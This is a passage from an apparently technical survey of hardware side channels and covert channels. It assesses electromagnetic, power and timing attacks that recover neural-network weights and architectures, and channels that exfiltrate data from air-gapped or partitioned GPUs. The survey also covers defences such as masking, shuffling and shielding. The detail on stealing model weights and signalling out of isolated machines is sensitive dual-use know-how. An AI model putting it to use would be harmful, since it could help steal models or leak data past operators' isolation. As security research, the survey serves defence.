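Horvath and colleagues also tried to read weights from an unmodified RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They placed an antenna 25 centimetres from the chip, then 100 centimetres away with a sheet of glass in between. Using TVLA on 300,000 traces, they detected changes in a single weight at 25 centimetres. During this test the card processed the same input 32 or 128 times in parallel.

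They then tried to recover weights from a distance of 100 centimetres. On this card, each result combines eight weights. The researchers assumed the attacker already knew seven of them and looked for the eighth, in each of three weight matrices. Because the weights in that layer lie in a narrow range, there were only 5,106 candidates. They used 4,000 different inputs and averaged 500 traces of each, for a total of 2 million traces.

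The correct weight came first in one matrix (rank 0), fifth in another (rank 4) and twelfth in the third (rank 11). Random guessing would put it around rank 2,550 on average, and would reach rank 11 or better about once in 400 tries. So the emission carries information about the weights at that distance. But the paper presents these three weights as examples and doesn't give a success rate over a larger sample. An attacker also wouldn't know the rank of the correct weight, so he would have to keep a dozen or more candidates for each weight and find another way to choose among them.

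Assuming seven known weights makes the problem much easier, because guessing all eight would mean searching a 128-bit space. An attacker who could hold the contribution of the other seven constant would need to search at most 44 bits per weight, which is large but feasible. But a language model first converts each piece of text into a fixed list of numbers, so the attacker cannot set those numbers freely. The researchers mention laser fault attacks as a possible way around this, but those would require physical access, which defeats the purpose of a distant antenna. They conclude that exploiting the far-field leak is not yet practical.

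An attacker may not need to recover all billion weights. Many developers adapt a public model with a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. An attacker who recognises the public model only has to recover the additional weights. This shortens the task, but each weight still has to be recovered separately.

### Architecture and workload

Horvath and colleagues could learn some things from the same RTX 4090 recordings without any statistics. A language model makes one pass through its layers for each token, or piece of text, that it generates, so they could count the tokens by looking at the trace. They could also see that larger batches took longer.

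Xiao and colleagues went further and reconstructed network architectures at a distance with a system called ModelSpy. A network's architecture is the number, order and types of its layers, along with settings such as the size of each layer. The attacker knows nothing about the victim's network and does not touch the machine, but needs his own GPUs to train a recognition program, preferably the same GPU model as the victim's.

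Training is the hardest part, because a program that recognises layers needs many labelled examples, and labelling radio recordings by hand is slow. The researchers noticed that the emission roughly follows the GPU's memory traffic, which a standard profiling tool can record and label automatically. They trained the program first on memory traffic from 2,300 architectures and then on radio recordings from 260 others. They tested it on 260 architectures it had not been trained on, using five consumer graphics cards. The recordings lasted 0.12 seconds on average.

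The program identified the correct layer type for 97.6% of the moments in the recordings and got 94.0% of the layer settings right. The paper's abstract gives these figures together with a range of up to 6 metres, but the antenna was 1 metre away by default. When the distance was varied for one of the cards, accuracy on layer types was 86.7% at 5 metres and 42.3% at 7 metres. A concrete wall lowered accuracy only slightly, from 97.1% to 96.1% for layer types and from 88.4% to 85.7% for settings.

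The 97.6% also overstates how completely the program reconstructs a network. It is measured over moments in time, so long layers weigh more than short ones, and the program had most trouble with some of the short ones. Xiao and colleagues also counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn each reconstructed list of layers into the true one. They averaged 14 corrections per 100 layers, and 20 per 100 for ResNet-101, a deep image network. The reconstructions were still usable. When the researchers retrained four reconstructed image networks on the original data, their accuracy came within about one percentage point of the originals'.

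Accuracy fell further when the attacker trained on different hardware or software from the victim's. Training on one generation of graphics card and testing on another reduced the average layer accuracy to 70.5%. A program trained on networks running in the AI software library PyTorch scored 66.9% on networks running in TensorFlow, another such library, although training on both solved this. For large language models, the paper shows recognisable patterns but gives no accuracy figures. The researchers leave models that run across several GPUs to future work, so the results do not show that ModelSpy could read the architecture of a commercial chatbot in a data centre.

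*TPUXtract* (2025) attacked a different kind of chip, Google's Edge TPU, which runs neural networks on small devices. The attacker did not know the victim's architecture, but had physical access, measured the radio emission with a probe close to the chip and could run his own networks on the same type of hardware. He worked through the network layer by layer, comparing the victim's emission with those of candidate layers, rather than training a recognition program in advance. The method recovered layer types, sizes and other settings, but no weights. Its reported accuracy was 99.91%, including for networks the researchers had not prepared for.

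### Observers without an antenna

An observer may not need any measuring equipment, because NVIDIA GPUs have built-in power and temperature sensors that users can read without administrator rights. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used these sensors in *Energon* to identify transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They considered a cloud service that divides one GPU among several customers. Each customer gets separate memory and computing resources, but the sensors measure the whole chip, so one customer's readings include the effects of another's work.

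The readings were coarse, at about seven per second, but the pattern was coarse enough to show up in them. In a translation model, the part that writes the output processes a longer sequence with each word it adds, and the power draw rose in visible steps. A small image network on the same card drew a steady 27.5 watts. Larger transformers used more power and heated the chip faster.

Chaudhuri and colleagues recorded two-minute traces of power and temperature on an A40, a data centre GPU, and trained a program to recognise models from 100 traces each. It identified the correct family of models more than 89% of the time on average, and the number of layers and attention heads (parallel units within a layer) every time. These results held when other processes were running. But the program chose among configurations from its training data, which is much easier than reconstructing an unknown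 network as ModelSpy does. The researchers also let the GPU cool to 28 °C between recordings, although they argue that a real attacker would not need to, because the victim's model would run continuously. NVIDIA responded that operators should disable the sensor readings for security-sensitive uses.

*GATEBLEED* (2025) used timing to detect activity in the matrix unit that some recent Intel server processors include for AI work. The processor powers down idle parts of this unit to save energy, so the next matrix multiplication takes longer while those parts power back up. An observer who can time operations, locally or over a network, can therefore work out whether the unit was busy a moment earlier. This matters for models that vary how much they compute depending on the input, such as those that send each input to one of several specialised subnetworks, called experts, or those that stop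 early when the answer's confidence score is high enough.

The researchers used these delays to identify the chosen expert with 100% accuracy in their tests. They also guessed with 81% accuracy whether a given example had been in a transformer's training data. The attacker needed no probe and learned about the data the model had processed, but did not obtain its weights or architecture.

### Why weights are harder to recover than architecture

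Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, distinguish two kinds of power analysis. An attacker can find the boundaries between layers from the shape of a trace, but needs statistics over many traces to recover weights, mainly because a weight has a much smaller effect on the trace. A layer keeps much of the GPU busy and moves large amounts of data through memory, often for milliseconds. Changing a weight alters a few bits in a register for about a nanosecond, while thousands of other threads run. ModelSpy could still recognise layers after reducing its recordings to 10,000 values per second, while BarraCUDA needed at least 5 billion values per second to recover weights.

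A model's architecture also contains less information than its weights, and most of it is predictable. Networks usually combine a few standard layer types with common sizes, so an attacker can collect examples in advance on their own hardware. A model has millions or billions of weights, and most of them could take any of thousands of values. An attacker who knows that a layer is a standard convolution still knows almost nothing about its weights.

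An attacker can recover a network's architecture without knowing the input, because a network usually runs the same layers in the same order whatever data it receives. In ModelSpy's tests, a single pass was enough. To recover a weight by correlation, the attacker must know the numbers the chip multiplied by it and observe it being multiplied by many different ones. Both Jetson attacks also started from a known architecture, which an attacker would otherwise have to recover first.

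### Masking and shuffling

Masking breaks the link between the emission and the secret by splitting the secret into random parts. Suppose a weight is 2 and arithmetic wraps round at 256, so that 256 counts as 0. For each run, the chip draws a random number, say 200, and replaces the weight with two shares, 200 and 58, which add up to 258, or 2 after wrapping. It multiplies each share by the input and keeps the results separate. On the next run, the shares might be 17 and 241.

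Each share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, whatever the weight is. The bit flips it causes are therefore independent of the weight, and even the correct guess has zero correlation with the emission at any one moment. The attacker has to combine measurements of both shares, which multiplies two noisy signals and very roughly squares the number of traces needed. An attack that needed 10,000 traces might need 100 million. Cryptographers call such attacks "higher-order". Kraken uses the same technique to gather more information about an unmasked weight.

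Shuffling changes the order in which the chip processes values, but not the values themselves. If the chip performs the nine multiplications of a small image filter in a new random order each time, it uses a given weight at a given moment in only one run out of nine. The correlation at that moment falls to a ninth, so the attacker needs about 81 times as many traces. Adding up the measurements from all nine moments reduces this to about nine times as many. But the running total now also depends on which weights came before, so the attacker can no longer predict that total by recovering the weights in order.

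Masking and shuffling both take time. Masking at least doubles the multiplications and needs a steady supply of random numbers, and a network's non-linear steps, such as replacing negative values with zero, are awkward to perform on separate shares. For networks with 16-bit weights, Horváth and colleagues suggest a faster defence, which is to start each running total with the layer's secret bias instead of zero. The attacker must then guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of combinations from about 65,000 to 4.3 billion. They and the Kraken researchers also recommend masking and shuffling, but neither paper tests them on a GPU.

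Neither masking nor shuffling does much to hide a network's architecture. An attacker can still see when a masked layer starts and stops, and the layer still moves its data through memory. Xiao and colleagues propose countering ModelSpy with radio jamming, which could also disrupt nearby Wi-Fi, or with dummy networks run alongside the real one, which slow it down. Horvath and colleagues point out that metal shielding would stop the far-field leak without masking or shuffling. Shielding would help much less against an attacker who can open the case and place a probe beside the chip.

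## Demonstrations of deliberate transmission by radio emission and power draw

Software can control what a computer radiates. In 1985, van Eck used a television to show whatever was on a user's monitor. In *Soft Tempest* (1998), Kuhn and Anderson used an ordinary PC monitor to transmit a signal they had chosen. They displayed a striped pattern that made the monitor's electron beam emit a signal an AM radio could play. With a cheap handheld radio, they heard a test melody everywhere in their laboratory and in nearby rooms. Reception was also good further away when they held the antenna close to the power lines, which seemed to carry more of the signal than the PC radiated directly. They expected a better antenna to work at several hundred metres but did not test one at that range.

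To steal data, malicious software would transmit it as tones instead of playing a tune. Kuhn and Anderson gave a typical rate of about 50 bits per second and a cost of about $100 for a radio and a cassette recorder, but no error rate. At that speed the software could send only selected data, so they suggested password files, keys and documents that it finds by searching the disk. Anyone in the room could see the stripes, so the attack would have to run after office hours.

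The researchers then hid a signal in an image that people could look at. A fine pattern of alternating dots looks like a uniform colour but radiates strongly. One part of their test image read "Oxford" on the monitor and "Cambridge" on an eavesdropping receiver. The receiver showed other shapes in the image clearly from rooms more than 20 metres away.

The same control over emissions can reduce leakage. Kuhn and Anderson's receiver picked up only the finest horizontal detail on the screen, so they filtered this detail out of the text. Users could hardly tell the difference, but the text disappeared from the receiver even with the antenna right beside the monitor. Like masking, this filtering does not stop malicious software from transmitting, because the software would draw its own pattern without the filter.

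Deliberate transmission can also serve purposes other than theft. Kuhn and Anderson proposed that software companies make their programs broadcast a licence number through the screen's radio emissions. Someone in a van outside an office could then count the copies in use, and twenty signals from a company with five licences would justify a search warrant.

### Memory traffic as a radio transmitter

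*BitJabber* (Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, 2020) demonstrated a much faster channel that used a computer's main memory. Like ModelSpy, it relied on the fact that reading and writing data changes the strength of the memory clock's radiation. A program on the machine, running without administrator rights, sent the message by accessing memory in a pattern that represented it.

Manufacturers build a slight variation into clock frequencies, which spreads the signal over a wide band and makes it harder to pick out from the noise. But the variation follows a regular cycle, so the receiver can estimate and undo it, which gathers the signal back into a narrow band and spreads out the background noise.

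Zhan and colleagues tested two unmodified Dell desktops in an office with normal radio noise. Their receiver was a directional antenna connected to a cheap software-defined radio, a device that digitises radio signals and leaves most of the processing to a computer. With the antenna close to the machine, where the signal was strongest, the first desktop sent 100,000 bits per second with an error rate of about 0.25%. At 300,000 bits per second, the error rate was 0.94%. The second desktop reached the same top speed with an error rate of 0.1%, apparently because it radiated more strongly and had less interference near its clock frequency.

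They then put the desktops 50 centimetres from a concrete wall 15 centimetres thick, with the receiver in the next room. At 100,000 bits per second, 0.5% of the bits from the first machine were wrong, and 0.3% from the second. The wall test did not include the faster signals, so the figure of 300,000 bits per second applies only at close range.

The researchers could receive a usable signal from up to about 3 metres away when the computer had a metal case, and from more than 8 metres when tempered glass replaced the metal side panel. In a longer version of the work, *A High-Speed, Long-Distance and Wall-Penetrating Covert Channel Based on EM Emanations*, Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos (2022) improved how the receiver aligns with the signal, added computers with newer memory and reported a range of more than 6 metres. Their summary table lists the highest rate (300,000 bits per second) and the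 greatest distance (6 metres) in the same row, along with a 0.1% error rate, but this does not mean that the channel achieved that rate at that distance.

Results like these depend heavily on the test conditions. An older channel called GSMem also uses memory emissions, and its inventors reported 1,000 bits per second with 0.087% errors. When Zhan and colleagues reproduced it with their cheaper radio, they measured 4.7% errors close to the first desktop and 38% through the wall. Random guessing would get 50% wrong. The second desktop had only 5.5% errors through the same wall. If errors are independent and affect zeros and ones equally, the capacity at a 38% error rate is 1 − H(0.38), or about 0.04 bits per bit sent, so GSMem's 1,000 bits per second would deliver at most about 40 bits of information per second.

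Yu, Fu and colleagues, including Zhang from the BitJabber team, later criticised demonstrations that used memory emissions for relying on ideal radio conditions and a fixed layout. BitJabber was tested with background noise, but the criticism of the layout applies because its antenna stayed in one place. A real attacker may be unable to choose the best spot or remain there.

BitJabber's relevance to AI hardware may also depend on which memory the sender uses, because BitJabber relied on the computer's main memory, while a graphics card keeps most of its working data in its own memory. Zhan and colleagues expect servers to radiate as strongly as desktops, but receiving one machine's signal would be much harder in a rack full of machines with similar clocks than in an office with a single PC.

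### Signals on the mains cable

Radio shielding does not stop a signal that leaves through the power cable. In *PowerHammer*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) sent data this way from air-gapped computers, which have no network connection to the outside. The processor is one of the largest users of power in a PC, so a program that alternates between heavy calculation and idling changes the current the whole machine draws from the mains. Like BitJabber, the program needed no administrator rights.

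The receiver was a current sensor that clamps around a cable without cutting it, connected to a laptop's audio input. When Guri and colleagues clamped it to a desktop PC's own power cable, the PC sent 1,000 bits per second without errors. With the clamp in the building's main electrical panel, the same PC sent 10 bits per second with 4.2% errors. The main problem at the panel was noise from other computers, network equipment, lights and a television on the same line, which masked most of the PC's signal. Distance mattered less, because signals at these frequencies lose little strength over the length of a building's wiring.

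The tests that found no errors were short. The researchers sent sequences of 200 random bits and repeated each panel test three times. A run of 600 bits without an error is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.5%.

A server, which is more relevant to AI hardware than a PC, performed much worse. Its signal was weaker, by about 15 decibels at the higher frequencies. The server sent 100 bits per second without errors, but the error rate rose to 1% at 200 bits per second, 4.8% at 333 and 26% at 500. Under the same assumptions about errors as before, the capacity is about 240 bits per second at 333 and under 90 at 500, so the faster speed delivers less information. A Raspberry Pi, a small low-power computer, reached only about 10 bits per second with 4.8% errors.

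Guri and colleagues measured a rate of 1,000 bits per second, which is a better guide than the 4,000 they calculated for more elaborate signals. Their own formulas do not support the higher figure. The rate formula gives 3,000 bits per second, and the bandwidth formula gives 35 kHz, while the usable part of the cable's spectrum was about 19 kHz wide.

Playing a video, typing a document or backing up files on the same computer weakened the signal but left it usable, while intensive calculation greatly raised the error rate. A machine that trains AI models does intensive calculation most of the time. Running the sender inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer of the kind cloud customers rent, cut its available frequency range by more than two thirds, and much of what remained was in the noisiest part of the spectrum.

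Interference rules offered no protection against PowerHammer, just as they had offered none for van Eck's screens. The US rules that the paper cites limit what a computer may put on the power line only at frequencies far above those PowerHammer uses. Most commercial power-line filters also target the higher frequencies.

### A message in a GPU's load

A sender on a busy AI machine could vary the GPU's work instead of competing with it. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, July 2026) did this for a different purpose, to study whether a cloud customer could destabilise a local power supply by making many GPUs raise and lower their power draw in step. The customer in this scenario has no special privileges and runs only work that the cloud service allows.

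In one short experiment in their paper, Ji and colleagues used a GPU to send bits by radio. A program varied the GPU's load, which changed its power draw and therefore its radio emissions. Each bit lasted 10 milliseconds, so the rate was at most 100 bits per second. The receiver was a laboratory software-defined radio with a near-field antenna, which picks up signals close to their source. Ji and colleagues report an accuracy above 99% and show a 50-bit test sequence that they recovered without error. They do not state the antenna's distance or the GPU model alongside these results.

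Fifty bits take half a second to send. Even with an average error rate of 5%, all fifty would arrive correctly about one time in thirteen, so the sequence cannot establish the 99% figure by itself. Ji and colleagues write only that the method "could potentially serve as a feasible covert channel".

Other measurements in the paper suggest that GPUs could signal faster. On an A100, a data centre GPU, a purpose-written program could swing the power draw by 135 watts up to 5,000 times per second. A modified training run for GPT-2, a small language model, produced larger swings of 215 watts up to 3,000 times per second. The training run would look less suspicious to a cloud provider, but sending a message with it would be harder because the timing of the swings depended on the training steps and the researchers could not set it precisely.

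An observer further along the power line would receive less of this signal. Ji and colleagues traced the disturbance from three workstations towards the grid and found that the computers' power supplies removed much of the fastest variation. Slower variations passed through, and the backup battery system strengthened some of them. Similar smoothing may have affected PowerHammer's server, although Guri and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

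### Moving a secret and obtaining one

The table compares the three channels. Its last two columns give the time each channel needs to send Millen's 512-bit key and a language model with a billion 16-bit weights, without allowing for error correction.

| Channel | Receiver | Bits per second | Errors | Key | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitJabber | Antenna close to a desktop | 300,000 | 0.1–0.9% | 2 milliseconds | 15 hours |
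| BitJabber | Antenna behind a concrete wall | 100,000 | 0.3–0.5% | 5 milliseconds | 44 hours |
| PowerHammer | Clamp on a desktop's cable | 1,000 | None found | 0.5 seconds | 6 months |
| PowerHammer | Clamp in the electrical panel | 10 | 4.2% | 51 seconds | 51 years |
| Bit2Watt | Near-field antenna by a GPU | 100 at most | None in 50 bits | 5 seconds | 5 years |

Any of these channels is fast enough to transmit a cryptographic key. Only BitJabber could transmit a small model in a reasonable time, and even at top speed it would need more than a year and a half to send a model with a trillion weights.

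All these times start when the sender is already running on the machine and has the secret. Zhan and colleagues put how the program gets onto the computer outside their scope, but suggest trickery, a USB device or physical access. They also assume that the program can obtain the secret, for example through a side channel inside the processor. So an attack with BitJabber could begin with leakage, which the program collects inside the machine and then transmits by radio.

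Guri and colleagues describe an attacker infecting the machine, planting the receiver and gathering data before transmitting anything. They cite malware, such as Fanny, that has reached air-gapped networks, so infection is possible. But their error tests used random bits, and Bit2Watt's used a test sequence. The researchers knew each message in advance, so they could count the errors. The experiments measure how well a channel carries data, and provide no evidence about how likely an attacker is to obtain anything worth sending.

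How much this omission matters depends on the attacker. For a criminal who wants a key from an isolated computer, breaking in may be most of the work. A cloud customer already controls the program that runs on a rented GPU. A data centre's operator controls the whole machine and may already hold the secrets on it, so getting them out may be the only difficult step.

Kraken's attempt to read weights from a metre away used 2 million traces. Singling out one weight among its 5,106 candidates takes log₂ 5,106, or about 12 bits, which BitJabber can send in 40 microseconds. This comparison makes a willing sender look far better than an eavesdropper, but it may be misleading.

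BitJabber's 300,000 bits per second are message bits that the sender already had and arranged to be easy to read. Kraken's 12 bits are what an observer would need to learn about a weight that nobody was sending, and the observer did not always recover them. BitJabber's sender can also use an error-correcting code, whereas nobody adds redundancy to a model's weights to help an eavesdropper.

The 12 bits from 2 million traces do not give a rate either, because traces have no fixed length and the same ones may also reveal other weights. If an attacker could reuse the 2 million traces to identify a million weights, the yield would be about 6 bits per trace instead of 6 millionths of a bit. Horvath and colleagues did not show that this is possible at a distance of one metre, so the true yield could be almost anywhere between those figures.

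The rule that capacity limits leakage doesn't connect the two numbers either, because BitJabber and Kraken used different hardware at different distances. One design achieved 300,000 bits per second, but the capacity of that channel may well be higher, so this speed would not be an upper limit on what an eavesdropper could learn, even with the same antenna beside the same desktop.

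## Experiments that use one channel for both purposes

A few studies allow a fairer comparison between a sender and a victim than BitJabber and Kraken do, because they use the same medium for both. The researchers write a program that signals through a physical or timing effect, then remove the program and use the same effect to observe a victim that is not signalling.

### The voltage regulator in a laptop

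A laptop's battery or adapter supplies 10 to 20 volts, but its processor runs at about 1 volt, so a voltage regulator steps the voltage down. The processor draws charge from a capacitor, which the regulator refills with a burst of current every one to four microseconds. These bursts emit electromagnetic radiation. An idle processor draws little charge, so the regulator saves energy by skipping some bursts, which weakens the emission.

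Sehatbakhsh, Yilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *A New Side-Channel Vulnerability on Modern Computers by Exploiting Electromagnetic Emanations*, used this emission to tell from outside whether a processor was busy or idle. To confirm the cause, they switched off the laptop's two power-saving features, one that adjusts the processor's speed and voltage and one that shuts down its idle parts. The emission followed the processor's activity as long as either feature was on, but once both were off, it stayed strong whatever the program did.

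Despite its title, *A New Side-Channel Vulnerability* first demonstrates a covert channel. A program without administrator rights kept the processor busy or idle according to the bits of a random message. In the submission draft, six laptops sent between 974 and 3,700 bits per second to a probe 10 centimetres away, with error rates of 0.2% to 3%. The draft's text gives an error rate below 0.1% at the top speed, but its results table gives 3%. With a larger antenna, the researchers received 1,110 bits per second at 2.5 metres with 0.8% errors, and 821 bits per second through a 35-centimetre wall with 0.6% errors.

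Researchers often start with a covert channel because a cooperating sender makes the result easier to interpret. If an observer fails to read a victim's secret, the effect may be too weak, the equipment or analysis may be poor, or the secret may not influence the effect. With a sender, the researchers know what the processor should have been doing at each moment and can count the receiver's errors. Successful transmission proves that the effect is measurable, and the data rate shows how quickly the receiver can follow its changes.

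The data rate also depends on the sender's software. Both Windows laptops stayed below 1,000 bits per second, while the other four laptops exceeded 3,000. The draft attributes this to Windows giving programs less precise control over how long they sleep. That slows a sender that signals by sleeping and waking, but it doesn't mean that a Windows laptop leaks correspondingly less about its user.

To test the side channel, the researchers removed the sender and had someone type. Each key press briefly wakes the processor, which produces a short burst in the emission. From 10 centimetres, the observer detected every keystroke in a text of 1,000 words. Through the wall, he detected 97%, with a false-positive rate of 0.7%. He also grouped the keystrokes into words, and about 70% of the words he found had the right length.

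But he did not find out which keys the person pressed. The draft cites earlier research suggesting that the time between keystrokes could narrow down the possibilities, but it does not test this. The observer learned only the password's approximate length and the rhythm of the typing, whereas a sender on the same laptop could transmit the password letter by letter.

### Contention between programs that share a GPU

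The other paired experiments need no antenna, because the observer is a program on the same machine as the victim. Most rely on contention, in which two programs compete for the same resource. A data link can carry only so much per second, so each transfer takes longer when two programs use it at once. A cache has limited space, so when one program loads its data, it may push out data that another program must then fetch again from slower memory.

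An observer can therefore learn about another program, without seeing its data, by timing his own work. He keeps sending small transfers over the link, and when one takes longer than usual, another program is probably using it. This is still a side channel even though he adds traffic, because he doesn't have the secret. A sender can use the same delays to signal by occupying the link or leaving it free, much as Lampson's service program signalled through the load on the system.

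Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025), in *NVBleed*, studied contention on NVLink, the fast connection between NVIDIA GPUs in one machine. Even a 4-byte transfer by one program delayed another program's transfer by more than 10%. A sender and receiver on separate P100 GPUs communicated at 60,710 bits per second with 1.9% errors. On newer V100s, in a machine rented from Google's cloud, the rate was 70,590 bits per second with 4.8% errors. The V100 channel is not clearly better, because if the errors were independent flips of single bits, the capacities would be about 53,000 bits per second on the P100s and 51,000 on the V100s.

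In the side-channel test, the victim ran one of 18 programs: eight molecular simulations and ten neural-network training jobs. The observer timed its own transfers on a link the victim was using, and a classifier trained on earlier traces guessed the program. When the victim used two GPUs, the best F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missed identifications, was 83% on the P100s and 97% on the V100s. With eight GPUs, the scores were 82% and 73% respectively. In another test on two V100s, the observer identified which of 50 animated characters the victim was rendering, with an F1 score of 87%.

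The paper's headline scores are higher, at 98% for programs and 92% for characters, but those attacks also read NVLink's built-in traffic counters. An NVIDIA driver update lets operators block ordinary users from reading these counters. An attack between two virtual machines, which scored 89% on characters, depended on the counters because the isolation between the machines stopped the observer from competing for the victim's link. The scores based on timing alone are the ones to compare with the covert channel, because both depend on the same delays.

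### Video engines and the link to the processor

A GPU also contains parts that do no general computation. *Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested five of them: the memory clock, the video encoder, the video decoder, the engine that processes JPEG images, and the PCIe link that connects the GPU to the rest of the computer. For the first four, the receiver did not need to measure delays, because the GPU reports the memory's clock frequency and how busy each engine is to any program that requests them. The clock and the encoder carried only 0.5 bits per second, and the decoder and the JPEG engine about 2. The paper gives no error rates for these four channels.

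The decoder provides one of the cleanest comparisons between a sender and a victim, because the receiver and the observer read the same usage figure at the same rate, five times per second. In the victim test, a person visited one of 40 popular websites with autoplay videos, and the observer's classifier identified the right website 89% of the time from one minute of readings. Identifying one of 40 equally likely websites reveals at most 5.3 bits. Over a minute, that is less than 0.1 bits per second, about a twentieth of the sender's rate. The true gap may be smaller, because Miao and colleagues report results only for one-minute traces, and shorter ones might have been enough.

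The PCIe link was much faster, carrying up to 6,800 bits per second with a 3.3% error rate, even between programs in separate hardware partitions. These partitions are NVIDIA's strictest way of dividing a GPU among users. Each has its own computing resources and memory, but all of them share the link. The time needed to copy data to one partition grew roughly in line with the number of partitions copying at once.

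An observer in one partition could also identify, with 94% accuracy, which of 12 language models a victim was running in another. The victim's software kept part of the model in the computer's main memory and moved weights across the link as needed, in a pattern that differed between models. This result is not strictly comparable with the covert channel, because the covert receiver timed its own copying, while the observer read the traffic figures that the GPU reports.

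### Faster covert channels on newer GPUs

*Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (Han and Talbot, 2026) examines the GPU's load/store units. Each processing block has one, which fetches data for the programs running there. The unit's fast memory has 32 banks, and requests for different data in the same bank have to wait for each other. Before reading cached data, the unit also checks whether the data is in the cache. It can do this check, called a tag lookup, for only one request at a time.

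A sender could delay a receiver on the same block by keeping either the banks or the tag lookup busy. With a sender and a receiver on every block, the tag lookup carried 20 million bits per second on the V100, 27 million on the A100 and 44 million on the H100. The banks carried 11.4, 18.0 and 29.3 million, respectively. Error rates were below 1% in all cases.

Han and Talbot attribute the growth to newer GPUs having more processing blocks and to each block supporting faster signalling. For the tag lookup, the V100, with 80 blocks, and the A100, with 108, both averaged 250,000 bits per second per block, so the whole increase between them came from the extra blocks. The H100, with 132 blocks, averaged about 333,000 per block. Extra blocks let a sender run more copies of the channel in parallel, but they don't make it easier to read a secret that a victim processes on one block.

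For their side channel, the researchers attacked AES, a standard cipher, running on a GPU server that encrypts any text the attacker submits. In a common AES implementation, the key determines which table entries the chip reads, and therefore which banks it uses. For a given text, some keys make the victim's parallel threads collide in the same bank more often, which slows the encryption. The attack works like correlation power analysis, but uses predicted delays instead of predicted power draw. On the H100, the researchers recovered the full 128-bit key from 25 million measurements.

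The covert channel and the key recovery exploit the same banks, but the sender and the victim were not measured under equal conditions. In the key recovery, the delays came from collisions among the victim's own threads, and the researchers timed the encryption directly on the GPU, without the noise that a remote attacker would face.

### Covert rates beside what victims revealed

NVIDIA's GH200, a more recent chip, combines a CPU and a GPU, and its counters track how often the GPU reads each region of the CPU's memory. Once a count is high enough, the system moves the data to the GPU's own memory. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found in *PAGE404* that separate hardware partitions share one limited set of counters, so one user's activity can push out another's counts. The moves also pass through the same driver software, where one user's activity can delay another's.

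The table sets the covert results of all these studies beside their results from victims. The NVLink scores use timing alone.

| Shared medium | Covert bits per second | Errors | What the observer learned about a victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop voltage regulator, probe at 10 cm | 974–3,700 | 0.2–3% | All keystrokes, but not which keys |
| NVLink, P100 | 60,710 | 1.9% | Which of 18 programs (83%) |
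| NVLink, V100 | 70,590 | 4.8% | Which of 18 programs (97%) or 50 characters (87%) |
| GPU memory clock | 0.5 | Not given | Not tested |
| GPU video encoder | 0.5 | Not given | Not tested |
| GPU video decoder | 2 | Not given | Which of 40 websites (89%) |
| GPU JPEG engine | 2 | Not given | Different usage for four image networks; no accuracy given |
| PCIe link | 6,800 | 3.3% | Which of 12 language models (94%) |
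| Load/store banks, H100 | 29.3 million | Below 1% | A full AES key |
| Load/store tag lookup, H100 | 44 million | Below 1% | A full AES key, from a modified program |
| GH200 access counters | 8,500 | 1.5% | Which of 10 GPU programs (94%) |
| GH200 data-moving delays | 8,100 | 4% | Which language model (about 90%) and the length of its prompt |

A channel's covert transmission rate is a poor guide to what an observer can learn about a victim through it. The video decoder carries 2 bits per second and NVLink on the V100 carries about 35,000 times as many, yet the observer identified websites through the decoder about as accurately as characters through NVLink. The scores are only loosely comparable because the tasks differ, but a slow channel is clearly enough to identify an activity that lasts a minute.

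In most of these results, the observer also chose from a short list that the researchers had prepared. None of the studies recovered a model's weights. If a company openly says which model it runs, an observer who identifies the model learns nothing secret.

### Does a covert channel show that secrets leak?

Han and Talbot list three things that a timing side channel normally needs: a program whose work depends on the secret, a hardware effect that makes this dependence observable, and a method of measuring the effect and recovering the secret from it. A covert-channel demonstration shows that the hardware effect exists and is measurable. It gives no evidence about a victim's program, because the researchers wrote the sender to make its work depend on the message. Readers nevertheless often infer from a covert channel that the same hardware leaks secrets.

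The capacity bound does not fill this gap, since a channel can have a high capacity while a particular victim leaks nothing through it.

In the AES experiments, Han and Talbot also tested a version of the program that stores 32 copies of the table, one in each bank, so that every thread reads from its own bank. The threads no longer collide when they read this table, whatever the key is, so those reads should reveal nothing through bank delays. The covert channel through the banks would still work on the same H100, because a sender can cause collisions deliberately. But the new layout opened another side channel, because it puts each table entry in a separate cache line, which makes the time for the tag lookup depend on the key. Han and Talbot used this channel to recover the full key from a million measurements.

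The two channels that Miao and colleagues did not test on victims both have a covert rate of 0.5 bits per second, but they probably don't leak the same amount of information. The memory clock speeds up when any program starts, even one that does nothing. An observer learns that the GPU is in use, which reveals very little if the GPU is always busy. The time the video encoder spends at full load grows with a video's length, resolution and frame rate, so it could well reveal something about what a victim is recording.

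A victim may also never use the part of the hardware that a sender would choose. On the GH200, the attack through the access counters recognised programs only when they used CPU memory. A program that keeps all its data in the GPU's memory doesn't affect these counters, but malicious software can deliberately use CPU memory to signal.

Low leakage also doesn't show that a channel is harmless. When Nazaraliyev and colleagues reported their findings, NVIDIA replied that it did not consider them a security issue, because the leakage was coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink. The researchers answer that their attacks do not require customers to share it. NVIDIA's description of the leakage is fair, since the observer estimated the length of a prompt to within 4.6 tokens on average but did not read any of its text. But a deliberate sender transmitting at 8,500 bits per second could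 pass Millen's 512-bit key between two supposedly isolated partitions in about 60 milliseconds.

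## Hardware and neural networks built to leak

In the paired experiments, a program was either signalling or not. A designer can blur this distinction by designing a machine so that its ordinary work reveals a secret. When the machine later runs, nobody on site is trying to communicate, its operators may be honest, and its emissions can look like ordinary leakage.

### A network whose running time reveals its answer

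Companies that can't design their own neural networks often buy them from a supplier. In *An Electromagnetic Covert Channel based on Neural Network Architecture*, Gu, Chen and colleagues consider a hostile supplier who wants to learn the output of a customer's network for each input. The customer runs the network on an air-gapped device, so the network can't send its outputs to the supplier over the internet.

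An ordinary image classifier does much the same calculations for every picture, so recognising a dog takes about as long as recognising a ship. The hostile network consists of separate yes-or-no models, one for each category. The device runs them in a fixed order and stops at the first positive result, so it runs one model for a picture in the first category and all ten for a picture in the tenth. Anyone who knows the order can work out the predicted category from the running time.

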